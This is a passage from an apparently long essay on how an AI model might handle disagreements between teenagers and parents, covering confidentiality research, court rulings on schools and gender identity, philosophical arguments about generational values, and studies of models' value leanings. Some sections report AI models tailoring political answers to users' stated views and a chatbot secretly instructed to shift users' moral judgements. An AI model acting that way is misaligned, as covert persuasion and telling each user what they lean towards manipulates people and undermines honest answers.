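Some parents react to a disclosure by punishing the child or worse. Elana Redfield of the Williams Institute, which studies sexual orientation and gender identity law, told Gooding that gay, bisexual and transgender children are overrepresented in child welfare systems (*Transgender rights return to the Supreme Court through unexpected question*, 2026). Some families threw these children out, and other children ran away from unsafe or unaccepting homes. This doesn't show how often a disclosure leads to a child being thrown out or running away, and most parents surely don't throw their child out. But an assistant can't tell which parents would, and it can't take the disclosure back.

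Teenagers also need practice in making up their minds in private. A girl may write on Monday that she hates her father's religion and change her mind by Thursday. If he reads it on Monday, she may feel she has to defend it. This argument is plausible but hard to test, and it covers only mistakes a teenager can recover from, so it doesn't apply to a plan to meet an online stranger alone.

The argument that researchers have tested most is that children will stop confiding if they expect adults to pass on what they say.

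### Whether children stop confiding

Carol Ford and her colleagues ran a randomised trial with 562 pupils at three suburban high schools in California, published as *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997). Each pupil listened to a recording of a visit to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or didn't mention it. Of the pupils who heard either promise, 46.5 per cent were willing to talk about sensitive subjects such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39 per cent of those who heard no promise. Sixty-seven per cent of those who heard a promise were willing to see the doctor again, compared with 53 per cent of those who didn't.

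Mentioning exceptions to confidentiality put some pupils off. Seventy-two per cent said they would return to the doctor who promised complete confidentiality, but only 62 per cent to the one who admitted there were limits. The doctor who admitted limits still did better than the one who left pupils unsure about confidentiality. More than half of the pupils said they wouldn't raise sensitive subjects even after a promise, so fear of disclosure can't be the only thing that keeps teenagers quiet. The pupils were also predicting how they would behave with an imaginary doctor.

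Surveys of real patients give similar results. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), 86 per cent of high-school students with a regular source of care said they would see their usual doctor about a physical illness, but only 57 per cent would go there with private questions about pregnancy, AIDS or drugs. In 2002 Diane Reddy and her colleagues surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin. Fifty-nine per cent said they would give up some or all of the clinics' services or delay tests and treatment for infections if the clinics had to tell parents about prescribed contraceptives, but hardly any said they would stop having sex.

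In 2000 the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr published a study of 703 fourteen-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They found that parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children volunteered, rather than from parents' questions or rules. Earlier researchers had concluded that closely monitored teenagers got into less trouble, but they had usually measured how much parents knew without asking how they knew it. Kiesner (2009) notes that when Stattin and Kerr considered all three together, only volunteering was reliably linked to children breaking fewer rules.

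That link doesn't prove that talking to parents keeps teenagers out of trouble, because a teenager who breaks few rules has less to hide. Parents in 2000 also had nothing like a transcript of their child's private questions, so monitoring may tell them much more now. But monitoring can backfire. In a study published in 2013, Skyler Hawk and his colleagues followed 497 Dutch adolescents from about age 13, along with both parents. Those who felt that their parents invaded their privacy had parents who knew less about them a year later. For mothers, this was partly because the children had become more secretive. A girl who discovers that her mother reads her chats can easily open another account.

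There is less evidence about chatbot conversations. In 2024 Yaman Yu and colleagues interviewed seven teenagers and 13 parents about generative AI. Parents who wanted to monitor their children's use relied on methods such as sharing an account or checking the history by hand, while the teenagers' worries included companies misusing their personal data. A sample of 20 people is too small to show how common these views are. A trial like Ford's, with an AI assistant instead of a doctor, would be more informative.

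### Why an assistant is not like a doctor

A doctor can examine a teenager, treat her and refer her to a specialist, so confidentiality brings her closer to help. An assistant may take the place of that help. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a third of American teenagers who used AI companions had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person. If a teenager stopped confiding in an assistant because it might tell her parents, she might keep the problem to herself or talk to her aunt. The medical studies can't show which is more likely.

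Doctors can also promise confidentiality more reliably than an AI company can. They have a professional duty of confidence and usually write only a summary of what a patient tells them. An AI company stores a user's exact words, its staff may review some of them, and a court can order it to hand them over. Altman (2025) argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that conversations with AI deserve the same legal protection as those with doctors and lawyers, and OpenAI was then asking policymakers to provide it. In the same post, he put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy. If a teenager was thinking of suicide, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

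Younger teenagers may be especially likely to overestimate how private a chat is. In *Understanding of and Barriers to Electronic Health Record Patient Portal Access*, patients aged 13 to 15 were more confident than those aged 16 to 18 that their talks with a doctor were confidential. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in treating young people with mental disorders, reports that these patients are often unsure what doctors may tell their parents. In one study it describes, most had never discussed confidentiality with their mental-health provider.

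Before a teenager confides in it, an assistant should therefore briefly tell her what her parents can see, what might trigger an alert, and that the company keeps her chats. Some teenagers will write less as a result, as Ford's experiment suggests, but the others will know what they are agreeing to.

### How doctors, counsellors and therapists draw the line

In *R (Axon) v Secretary of State for Health* (2006), Sue Axon, a mother of teenage daughters, challenged government guidance that let doctors in England advise girls under 16 about contraception and abortion without telling their parents. Mr Justice Silber ruled against her, holding that doctors could keep such advice confidential under much the same conditions Lord Fraser had set in *Gillick*. He also held that once a child was competent to decide, her parents' right to family life did not entitle them to be told.

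Silber also considered evidence from 1985, when a ruling in favour of Victoria Gillick briefly meant that doctors generally needed parents' consent. The rate at which girls under 16 sought contraceptive advice fell from 1.7 to 1.2 per thousand residents. This is stronger evidence than a survey because it shows what girls did, though other changes that year may have contributed to the fall.

English doctors' duty of confidentiality has limits. The General Medical Council, which regulates them, says they should usually share information about abusive or seriously harmful sexual activity involving a young person. Its warning signs include a large difference in age, maturity or power, a partner in a position of trust, and the use of force, pressure or bribes. Doctors should also usually report sexual activity involving a child under 13. They give the information to people or agencies that can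 protect the child, who may not include the child's parents.

American school counsellors work under similar rules but have a greater duty to parents. Their professional association tells them to explain the limits of confidentiality to pupils and to break confidentiality when necessary to prevent serious and foreseeable harm. It also asks them to respect parents' rights to guide their children. Therapists often agree at the start of treatment what they will and won't tell parents, who may have a legal right to see the records.

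Therapists may also have to protect people other than their patient. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient had told his therapist he intended to kill a young woman. The therapist alerted the campus police, but nobody warned the woman or her family, and the patient killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

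These professions break confidence over serious harm, but not over a parent's disapproval alone. An assistant can do the same. However, it can't meet the child in person or follow up a week later, so it has more reason than a doctor to involve a trained person before anyone contacts the family.

### What courts have decided about schools

American courts are deciding whether a public school may keep a pupil's gender identity from parents. In March 2026, Justice Kagan counted almost 40 such cases under way.

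Ludlow, Massachusetts, requires school staff to use the name and pronouns a pupil asks for, and not to tell parents unless the pupil agrees. In 2025 the federal appeals court for the First Circuit held that this did not infringe the parents' constitutional rights, although it acknowledged the "fundamental importance" of their claim to be informed (quoted in Who-cester, *Ludlow case leaves in place First Circuit ruling for the district*, 2026). The Supreme Court declined to review the case, *Foote v. Ludlow School Committee*, on 20 April 2026 (Religion Clause, *Certiorari Denied in Challenge to School Policy on Gender Transitioning Students*, 2026), and gave no reasons. The ruling stands in the First Circuit, but the refusal to hear the case doesn't mean that the justices agree with the result.

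Seven weeks earlier, in *Mirabelli*, the U.S. Supreme Court had provisionally sided with objecting parents in California by letting an order take effect. The order forbids schools to mislead those parents about how their child presents at school and requires schools to follow the parents' instructions on names and pronouns. The Court refused the same relief to teachers, and it has not finally decided whether parents have a right to be told.

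Lower courts have begun to apply *Mirabelli*. In *City of Huntington Beach v. Gavin Newsom* (2026), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that forbids schools to make staff disclose a pupil's gender identity without the pupil's consent. The court read *Mirabelli* as giving objecting parents a right to any information a school has about their child showing symptoms of gender dysphoria, which is distress at a mismatch between one's sex and one's gender identity. But the order covers only seven parents while the appeal continues, and Equality California, which supports the law, stresses that the law remains in force for everyone else. In New York, a mother sued a school district that had treated her twelve-year-old daughter as a boy without telling her. Coleman (2026), in *Federal Appeals Court Revives Mother’s Lawsuit Over School’s Secret Sex Transition*, reports that the Second Circuit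 revived the case in June and told the lower court to reconsider it in light of *Mirabelli*, without ruling that the mother was right.

Much of the remaining argument is over whether parents have to ask. Justice Barrett thought it significant that California's schools withheld the information even from parents who expressly asked for it. Wickham's *Coalition urges 9th Circuit to uphold parental rights* (2026) cites lawyers for the parents, who say the state now argues that parents have no right to know unless they specifically ask. LAist's *Judge says Chino Valley Unified can disclose a student's gender identity* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a judge allowed the school district to answer parents who ask but continued to block its policy of notifying every parent. K-12 Dive counts at least six states that require schools to tell parents in some circumstances, and two more that require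 it only if parents ask.

The Supreme Court is due to hear a related case on 7 December 2026 about a Washington State law on runaways. When a runaway is seeking gender-affirming or reproductive care, the law lets a shelter contact a state agency instead of the parents, and the agency must then try to notify the parents. The justices will consider only whether parents can sue before their own child has run away. According to the state's figures in Gooding's article, shelters made no calls about runaways seeking such care in more than three years, but made over 185 about runaways in other circumstances.

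None of these rulings binds OpenAI. A school whose teachers call a girl by a boy's name all day is also doing more than keeping a confidence, and in *Mirabelli* the Court objected to this active part in the child's transition as well as to the concealment. An assistant that merely doesn't report a conversation does less. Its developer should still take seriously the argument that adults who mislead parents about a child's mental health can stop them from getting the child help. It should also take seriously a complaint from Erchull, a lawyer at the gay and transgender rights group GLAD Law. He told Education Week (2026) that he saw no limit in the ruling on how slight a sign of gender identity schools might have to report, and that he thought the ruling neglected young people's own voices.

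### Nadia's boyfriend

In the SECRET case, the assistant shouldn't tell Nadia's parents about her boyfriend. He is her own age and nothing suggests danger, so they would learn only that she is doing something they disapprove of. They may punish her for it, and she would probably never confide in an assistant again.

The assistant can tell her what her parents can see on a linked account and how to lock her phone. It should also tell her that it can't guarantee they won't find out, because her classmates may talk or her mother may pick up the phone while it is unlocked.

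The assistant should decline to invent a study group as Nadia's alibi, or to write a message that seems to come from a friend's mother. Nadia's parents can look after her without knowing who she likes, but they need to know roughly where she is. If she didn't come home one evening, the false story would send them to the wrong house.

A locked phone only keeps information from Nadia's parents, while an invented study group gives them a false belief that they will act on. The two differ in this way even though, as Nadia might object, both keep her parents from knowing the truth. An assistant that explains phone locks does help Nadia a little, and her parents might object that it has already taken her side. But people lock their phones every day for the same reason, and the assistant would just as readily help her parents write a family rule about phones.

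The assistant could also ask what she thinks her parents would do, since she may be wrong about them. Perhaps she could tell her mother first, and the assistant could help her plan that conversation. If she replies that her father would beat her, the problem is no longer only a conflict of values. The assistant may then help her hide the relationship while she contacts a relative, a teacher or a child-protection service.

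### If one fact changes

Suppose the boyfriend is 24. The assistant should stop helping Nadia hide the relationship, because the secrecy now mainly protects him. It should tell her plainly that a 24-year-old man who wants a secret relationship with a 15-year-old is a danger to her, even if he is kind, and urge her to tell an adult she trusts today. If she won't, a trained reviewer should read the conversation and decide whether to alert her parents or a child-protection agency. OpenAI's published list of parental alerts should include sexual exploitation by an adult, but it doesn't. An age gap alone wouldn't always justify an alert. If he were 17 and at the same school, the assistant might ask a few more questions but would have no reason to contact anyone.

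The answer also changes if he is fifteen but is pressuring her, for example by demanding her passwords and threatening to post an intimate picture if she leaves him. The threat works partly because she is afraid of what her parents will do when they see the picture, so helping her hide the situation from them would give him more power over her. The assistant should ask whether she is safe now, advise her to save his messages, and point her to a service that helps minors get such pictures taken down. It should encourage her to tell a parent and offer to help her write the first few sentences. If she would rather tell her school counsellor, that may be enough. If he threatens to hurt her, or she mentions suicide, someone who can protect her should be told even if she objects.

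Now suppose the original facts hold, but Nadia's mother asks the assistant from her own account whether Nadia is seeing anyone. It will normally have no access to Nadia's chats and can say so. On a shared account it may know the answer, and it must not say no. It should reply that it doesn't pass on what one family member has told it unless somebody is in serious danger. It has to give that reply even when there is nothing to hide, because refusing only when Nadia had a boyfriend would reveal that she had one. Her mother can still scroll up and read the conversation, so the assistant should have warned Nadia about the shared account before she wrote anything.

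Her mother may then ask Nadia directly. The assistant can help Nadia prepare an honest answer, such as that there is something she isn't ready to talk about yet, though her mother may well guess what it is.

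## Whether the assistant can judge which generation is right

Even if Nadia told her mother everything about the boyfriend, they would still disagree about whether a fifteen-year-old should have one. If the assistant could tell which of them has the better values, it might seem simplest to take her side. Of the three well-known arguments about how to tell, one favours the young, one the old, and one whatever the child will be glad of as an adult.

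### Newer values and moral progress

The argument for the young runs as follows:

1. Most of the great changes in moral opinion in the past were improvements.
2. Whatever made them improvements is still at work.
3. So when two generations disagree, the younger one is more likely to be right.

The usual examples of moral progress are the end of slavery, of judicial torture and of laws that kept women from voting. But the argument needs an account of what makes a change an improvement. Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell offer one in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). In their view, people can progress when they live up to their principles better, start to condemn something they used to tolerate, such as sexual harassment, or stop condemning something harmless, such as lending money at interest. They are most interested in inclusion, which means recognising the moral standing of people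 and animals who did not count before.

Buchanan and Powell argue that people evolved to turn against outsiders when they sense disease, scarcity or attack, and to be more generous when they feel safe. On their view, inclusion doesn't spread by itself. If they are right, a generation that grows up frightened may be less inclusive than its parents, and nobody can assume that the causes of past progress are still at work.

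People who claim that past changes were improvements are judging them by today's values, which those changes produced. Almost any history would look like progress to the people living at the end of it. This objection is weaker for some changes, such as the abolition of slavery. Slaveholders knew they would hate to be slaves, so one can criticise slavery by standards they already held.

The choice of examples is harder to defend. Early in the twentieth century, many scientists and reformers considered it progressive to try to improve the population by controlling who had children. About thirty American states passed laws that allowed forced sterilisation, and the Catholics who objected looked old-fashioned. In 1966 Chinese students calling themselves Red Guards beat their teachers, and some denounced their own parents, in a campaign against old ideas and customs. A fair count would include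 every new moral idea that young people took up, but later generations have forgotten most of the ideas that were dropped.

A defender of the argument can point to how a change came about. People are more likely to have improved their views if they corrected a factual mistake, listened to someone they had ignored or noticed their own inconsistency. That is a good test, but it doesn't depend on a view's age, since an old view can pass it and a new one can come from an advertising campaign. An assistant can use it without comparing generations. If a father disapproves of his son's gay friend because he thinks homosexuality is an illness, the assistant can tell him that psychiatrists gave up that classification decades ago. He may still have a religious objection, which the correction doesn't address.

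### Older values and the test of time

Edmund Burke thought, in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), that each person's stock of reason is small and that people do better to draw on what nations have built up over centuries. Friedrich Hayek turned this into a theory of cultural evolution, most fully in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). In his account, groups lived by different rules about property, honesty and family, and those whose rules served them well grew, while others copied or joined them. A rule can therefore be useful even if nobody who follows it knows why, so a teenager's failure to see the point of a rule doesn't show that it has none.

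This argument assumes that harmful rules tend to die out, but many don't. Slavery lasted for thousands of years and foot-binding in China for about a thousand, partly because the people who enforced them benefited. The process Hayek described selects rules that help a group to grow, and such rules may badly harm some of its members.

Burke's admirers can reply that they only want to give old rules the benefit of the doubt. G. K. Chesterton made this point in 1929 when he wrote that a reformer shouldn't remove a fence across a road until he has found out why somebody put it there. This is sensible advice, and an assistant can easily follow it by asking Nadia what her parents hope she will get from the religious classes before it helps her argue against them.

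The argument also depends on whether the conditions in which a rule worked still exist. Strict rules about courtship developed when there was no reliable contraception and a pregnancy could ruin a girl's life. That reason for the rules is much weaker now, but older or more confident people still take advantage of younger ones, which is as good a reason as ever. Some questions, such as those about chatbots, are too new for earlier generations to have left any tested rules.

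Parents' values aren't always old, either. A father may have picked up his views on discipline from a book he read when his son was born. Hayek's theory also depends on some people breaking the rules, since otherwise there would be nothing new to select from, and he wrote an essay explaining why he was not a conservative. His argument supports giving the young some freedom to experiment, at least where failure wouldn't do much damage.

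### What the grown child will endorse

The third argument is meant to avoid ranking the generations. Parents and advisers are supposed to act for the child's sake, and the adult she becomes will know best how her upbringing turned out. So they should choose what that adult will endorse.

The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why such judgments are hard even for someone choosing for herself. A woman with no children can't know what being a mother would be like for her, and becoming one may change what she cares about. Her present wishes therefore seem a poor guide, but she can't consult her future wishes either, because they depend on what she chooses. Leaving or joining a religion may pose the same problem.

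Richard Pettigrew proposes a way to decide in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). A person should take account of what her past, present and future selves value, and choose the option with the highest weighted average:

value of an option = (weight of past self × value to past self) + (weight of present self × value to present self) + (weight of future self × value to future self)

The weights add up to one, and Pettigrew does not fix the same weights for everybody.

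Suppose that if Nadia stays in the classes, she will become a believer who rates her religious life at 9 out of 10, and that if she leaves, she will become a secular adult who rates her secular life at 9 as well. Each choice produces an adult who endorses it, so, as in Feinberg's circle, her future ratings can't decide between them. Suppose also that she now rates staying at 3 and leaving at 6. If she gives her present and future ratings equal weight, staying scores 6 and leaving scores 7.5. But then the result depends entirely on what she values at fifteen, which her parents say should not decide the matter.

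Elizabeth Harman pointed out in 2009 that being glad of a choice later doesn't show it was a good one. A girl who has a baby at fourteen may always be glad she did, because she loves the child, even if it would have been better to wait. People can also endorse an upbringing that taught them to expect very little.

One fix is to count endorsement only from adults who know about other ways of life and could take one up. This rules out an upbringing that works by hiding the alternatives. It doesn't settle most family disagreements, because many devout and secular adults would meet this condition.

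### What being right would involve

Whether the assistant could pick the right side also depends on what it means for a moral view to be right. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are correct, then when Nadia says she is entitled to stop attending and her parents say she isn't, one side is mistaken. Realism implies that the question has an answer but doesn't provide a way to find it. It also doesn't favor either generation, since a belief's age doesn't affect whether it is true.

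A relativist about cohorts would say that a moral judgement is true only by the standards of people born at about the same time. Nadia and her mother could then both be right by their own cohorts' standards, and the assistant would have no correct side to take. It would be choosing whose standards to apply. But this view implies that a man who opposed slavery in a generation of slaveholders was wrong until enough people his age agreed with him. People in the same cohort also don't all share one set of standards. On same-sex marriage, for example, Americans differ more by party than by age.

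Conciliation is a view about how to treat disagreement as evidence. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. On this view, each should become less sure of their answer. Thomas Kelly objects that it also matters who reasoned well, so the friend who got the sum right has better grounds for her answer than the one who made a mistake.

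Families rarely meet the condition that both sides be equally well placed to judge. Nadia's mother knows more about marriage and regret, while Nadia knows more about her school and her own feelings. Adam Elga noticed that people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about so much else that neither regards the other as an equally good judge. Even when conciliation applies, it concerns how confident people should be, not what they should do. A girl who is half persuaded that God exists still has to decide whether to attend all, some or none of the classes.

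An assistant learned to write from people on both sides of these questions, so it has at least as much reason as Nadia to be unsure. But it doesn't have to doubt everything. Hardly any informed person now defends slavery, and an assistant can condemn it with confidence whatever its users' ages.

The speed of a change can't settle the matter either. Bayes's rule shows why:

odds that the new view is better, given fast change = odds beforehand × (chance of fast change if it is better ÷ chance of fast change if it is worse)

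Good arguments can change opinion quickly, and so can fashion, fear and propaganda. Acceptance of same-sex marriage spread fast, and so did sterilisation laws. If fast change is equally likely whether the new view is right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The fact that Nadia's generation abandoned her parents' views in fifteen years is therefore not evidence for either side. Learning why the change was fast could shift the odds. It would count for the new view if people changed their minds because they got to know gay neighbours, and against it if they did so because a newspaper invented a scandal.

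### Which generation the models resemble

An ideal judge would therefore have to examine each dispute on its merits. An actual assistant would bring leanings of its own.

*The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether those leanings are closer to the views of younger or older people. It compared six language models' answers to World Values Survey questions with those of people in six age groups, from 18–24 to 65 and over, in 62 countries. For each of 13 subjects, such as religion or trust, it ranked the age groups by how close their answers were to the model's. The models' answers were generally closer to those of younger Americans than older ones. The pattern was less clear in Ethiopia and Nigeria, and it did not hold for every subject.

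These results are mainly of historical interest, because the models included GPT-3.5 and several small systems that few people still use. Ranking by closeness also hides whether a difference is tiny or large, and on some questions the models were far from every age group. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences can push a model to an extreme, such as a firmer atheism than most atheists hold. They also told one of the models to answer as someone of a given age and country. On 8 of the 13 subjects, this did not bring its answers closer to that age group's.

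*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 matched the latest round of the World Values Survey better than earlier rounds, at least for countries whose opinions they already matched well. The paper suggests this is because the people who rate models' answers during training are alive now, and because the internet holds far more recent text than old text.

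*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) tested four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It asked each model to estimate how adults in 40 countries would answer ten survey questions. When the prompt gave no year, the models' estimates resembled surveys taken on average 4.5 to 7 years before each country's latest one. Three of the four models made countries look more tolerant and more concerned with self-expression than they are, but three also made them look slightly more traditional about religion and authority, so the errors don't consistently favor the values of the young.

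The models reproduced changes in values poorly. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, a model typically reproduced between 45 and 68 per cent of the movement. In six others, including India, Japan and Indonesia, values had reversed direction, and the four models reproduced the reversal adequately in four of 24 cases. If a family emigrated from one of those six countries, the assistant may assume that values there have kept moving in the direction they were going when the parents left. This is much the same mistake as assuming that values keep improving over time.

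The study measured what models believe about other people, which is different from what they favour themselves. Tests of the latter point in several directions:

- In *BiasLab*, nine of ten models leaned towards older workers when the question was whom to hire, though mostly only slightly (*BiasLab* (2026)).
- Models that invent a story without being told anyone's age mostly write about young adults, according to *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026).
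- Every model in *PoliticsBench* (2026) disapproved of teaching gender theory in elementary schools, which would please many of the parents who sued over storybooks in Maryland, but the models split on other subjects.

Part of an assistant's leaning may come from reward models, which developers train to predict how people would rate a reply and then use to train the assistant. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven publicly available reward models. All seven ranked age groups in much the same order, so assistants trained with different ones could end up with a similar lean. Among Americans, they best matched Southerners with less schooling, which doesn't fit well with the idea that AI training simply rewards the opinions of young graduates.

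Models can also be less accurate about older people. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) tested how well three models predicted individuals' survey answers and found that, on one question, the errors were largest for people aged 56 and over. On a question about vaccine safety, the errors differed more by political party than by age. An assistant asked to explain a grandmother's views to her granddaughter may therefore get them wrong without being biased against the grandmother.

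*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) compares the preferences of GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, with those of a panel of education experts. Autenrieth wrote 144 descriptions of how an AI might behave with pupils and had the model choose between every pair ten times. Its choices were almost perfectly consistent. They mostly agreed with the experts where the experts agreed with one another, and departed from them where the experts were divided.

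One such subject was what comfort an AI should offer a pupil. Of 17 experts, only one preferred an AI that gives emotional support itself, eight preferred one that notices distress and refers the pupil to a person, and eight thought both could be right. GPT-5.1 gave priority to responding to emotions. It therefore favored a definite approach to something many parents object to, and the experts' preferences don't account for why it favored that approach over another.

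### How little one dilemma shows

*C-VARC*, a set of Chinese value rules, includes a dilemma about a child's autonomy. GPT-4o and the models from Qwen, Llama, Doubao and DeepSeek chose what the child wanted, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the parent's authority. This one dilemma doesn't establish that Claude generally sides with parents.

It would be a mistake to generalise from this dilemma, which the researchers picked as an illustration because the models disagreed about it. Two OpenAI models took opposite sides, so the result doesn't even characterise one company's models. The same model could also answer differently when the dilemma is about a fourteen-year-old's haircut than when it is about her medicine.

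One dissenter among the 17 models was enough to count as a split, so the finding that they split on 65.4 per cent of the dilemmas doesn't show how deeply they disagreed. If each model independently departed from a common answer 6 per cent of the time, all 17 would agree on about 0.94¹⁷, or 35 per cent, of the dilemmas, and the other 65 per cent would still count as splits. Real disagreement is probably less random than this. To learn whether a model favours parents, a developer would need to ask it hundreds of family dilemmas, several times each, varying the child's age, the stakes and the wording.

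### An answer that depends on who asks

A parent and child who ask an assistant the same political question in different words may get different answers. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on political questions worded in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing only the vocabulary reversed which side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of question pairs for the seven models with downloadable weights and 4.2 per cent for the other three. Building an assumption into the question, such as that immigration strains public services, generally moved the answers further.

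The models also adapted to users' stated politics. On a five-point scale, Claude Haiku 5.5's answers to self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points, and GPT-6 Luna's differed by 0.68. The user's age made very little difference, which is reassuring in one way, since these models did not treat young users as liberal by default.

The study used single questions about politics, so it can't show what happens over months of chats about a family quarrel. But it suggests a serious problem with using an assistant as a judge. The verdict may depend on who describes the quarrel, in which case it doesn't establish which generation is right. Nadia might ask whether parents can force their beliefs on a teenager, and her father might ask whether parents should give up on a child's religious education because she finds it dull. Each could get an answer that leans their way and tell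 the other that the AI agrees.

### How an assistant can change a user's mind

An assistant's leanings would matter less if people ignored them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, and then discuss some of them with a chatbot. One act was a manager promoting a relative despite her poor work. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to argue for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below.

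When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell by about half a point and stayed down. Ratings did not change for acts that participants had only discussed neutrally with a second chatbot. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so they seem not to have noticed that the first was trying to persuade them.

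The design leaves some doubt. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. Ratings of acts in the neutral condition started near the middle, so they had less room to move. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this explanation out, but choosing the direction of the push at random would be more convincing. The comparison for strictness also used data from only 26 people.

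A larger trial shows that an AI can persuade people without being instructed to. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports on 2,004 people who looked at mock search results on disputed public issues, some of which came with an AI-written summary. People who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its stance than people who saw none. A summary at the top of the page changed attitudes more than one in the middle.

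Neither experiment tested teenagers or religious belief, and two weeks is short compared with a childhood. Still, if the assistant gives Nadia a one-sided summary of the case against her parents' religion, the summary may affect her beliefs even though she only asked for information.

### Whether models entrench what people already think

Developers train new models partly on what people write and prefer, and assistants may already have influenced both. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop could entrench existing beliefs and make a population's opinions less varied.

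Their mathematical model has one AI and a number of people trying to estimate some true quantity. The AI learns from the people's beliefs, and they learn from the AI's summary. The trouble is that each person treats the summary as independent evidence, although her own opinion went into it. She counts her opinion twice, the AI learns the more confident version, and the error goes round again. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. The group never settles on the truth if

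(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 people and one AI, trust just above 0.1 in each direction is enough. But this result depends heavily on how trust changes with the size of the group. If the AI's trust in each person were 0.01, so that their combined influence on it was 1, the condition would become λ₂ > 1, meaning people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also leaves out people talking to one another.

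The researchers then ran simulations with 100 copies of a small language model. Each copy held opinions on questions from an internet debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views. The opinions were spread out at first but ended up bunched near one extreme. Language models played every part, so the simulations show how the loop might work but don't show how people behave.

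Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in real users' messages were across about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations over roughly a year, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. After each of three switches to a newer version, the trend on the main measure turned downwards. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call this early-stage evidence. People can also write about fewer subjects without changing any of their beliefs.

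The hypothesis is therefore plausible but unproven. If it is correct, it is bad for both parents and children. Burke and Hayek relied on many people trying out different ways of living, and those who believe in progress rely on dissenters whom the majority at first finds absurd. A model that kept giving everyone the opinions of the 2020s would hamper both, and might make it harder for a girl born in 2040 to think of something her parents had not.

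### Whether declining to judge is neutral

These findings give an assistant good reason not to say which generation is right. It has no reliable shortcut for deciding, its leanings vary with the subject and the wording of the question, and it talks to so many people that a mistake could spread. But a parent may reply that refusing to take sides still favors one side.

John Rawls distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A policy is neutral in aim if its justification doesn't assume that one side's view of life is better, and neutral in effect if it leaves every side as strong as before. Declining to judge can be neutral in aim, because Nadia and her parents could all accept that the assistant is a poor judge of religion, whatever they believe about God.

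No reply from the assistant, including silence, would leave both parents and child exactly where they were. If it sets out the best case for and against her parents' religion, a girl who has heard only one side now hears the other, and her parents lose some influence. If it refuses to discuss the subject, her parents gain influence, because her religious classes continue and nobody answers her questions. In an atheist family whose daughter is drawn to the church next door, discussion would help the case for religion and refusal would help the case for atheism.

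No policy can have neutral effects, so one-sided effects alone don't make a policy wrong, though they can reveal a problem with it. If thousands of teenagers read supposedly balanced answers and nearly all changed their views in the same direction, one side might have better arguments, or the model might present that side more skillfully. The developer should find out which explanation is correct.

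Some parents will object that the reasons aren't neutral either, because presenting both cases assumes that a girl ought to think for herself. They have a point, since an assistant that answers a direct question honestly is acting on a value that some communities reject for the young. The earlier argument about leaving a community also supports this value, because people can't use a right to leave if nobody will tell them what lies outside. A developer should make this argument for honest answers openly, without claiming to have no values.

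An assistant that declines to rank the generations can still correct a false statement, point out that an argument doesn't follow, and tell a father that he must not beat his daughter, whatever his grandparents thought. If Nadia asks what it thinks of her parents' religion, it can tell her that its training has probably given it leanings that it can't fully see, and that she would do better to examine the arguments than to rely on its opinion.

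A developer can check whether the reasons are as neutral as it says by reversing the case. It could give the model a case in which a fifteen-year-old's secular parents want her to stop going to a prayer group, and compare the answer with the one for Nadia. If the model praises one girl for thinking for herself and gently asks the other whether her friends are pressuring her, it has taken a side.

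## Rules an assistant could follow, tried on five cases

An assistant that won't say which generation is right still has to answer Nadia, her parents and her aunt. Its developer can't write separate instructions for every family, so the assistant needs a general rule about whose values count when family members disagree.

### Six rules

Under the speaker rule, the assistant does what the person talking to it asks, within the limits that apply to everyone. The best defence is that a tool should serve whoever is using it. A librarian lends a girl a book without ringing her mother first, and people ask more honest questions when nobody else controls the answers. Many AI researchers similarly hold that a system should be aligned with its user's intentions. The philosopher Iason Gabriel objects in *A Matter of Principle* (2025) that this gives too little guidance once several people are involved.

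A request can also be a poor sign of what even one person values. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, point out that a system that records only preferences can't tell whether someone puts career before relationships out of ambition or because of social pressure. Nadia, likewise, may want to quit her religious classes because of her convictions or because a friend teased her.

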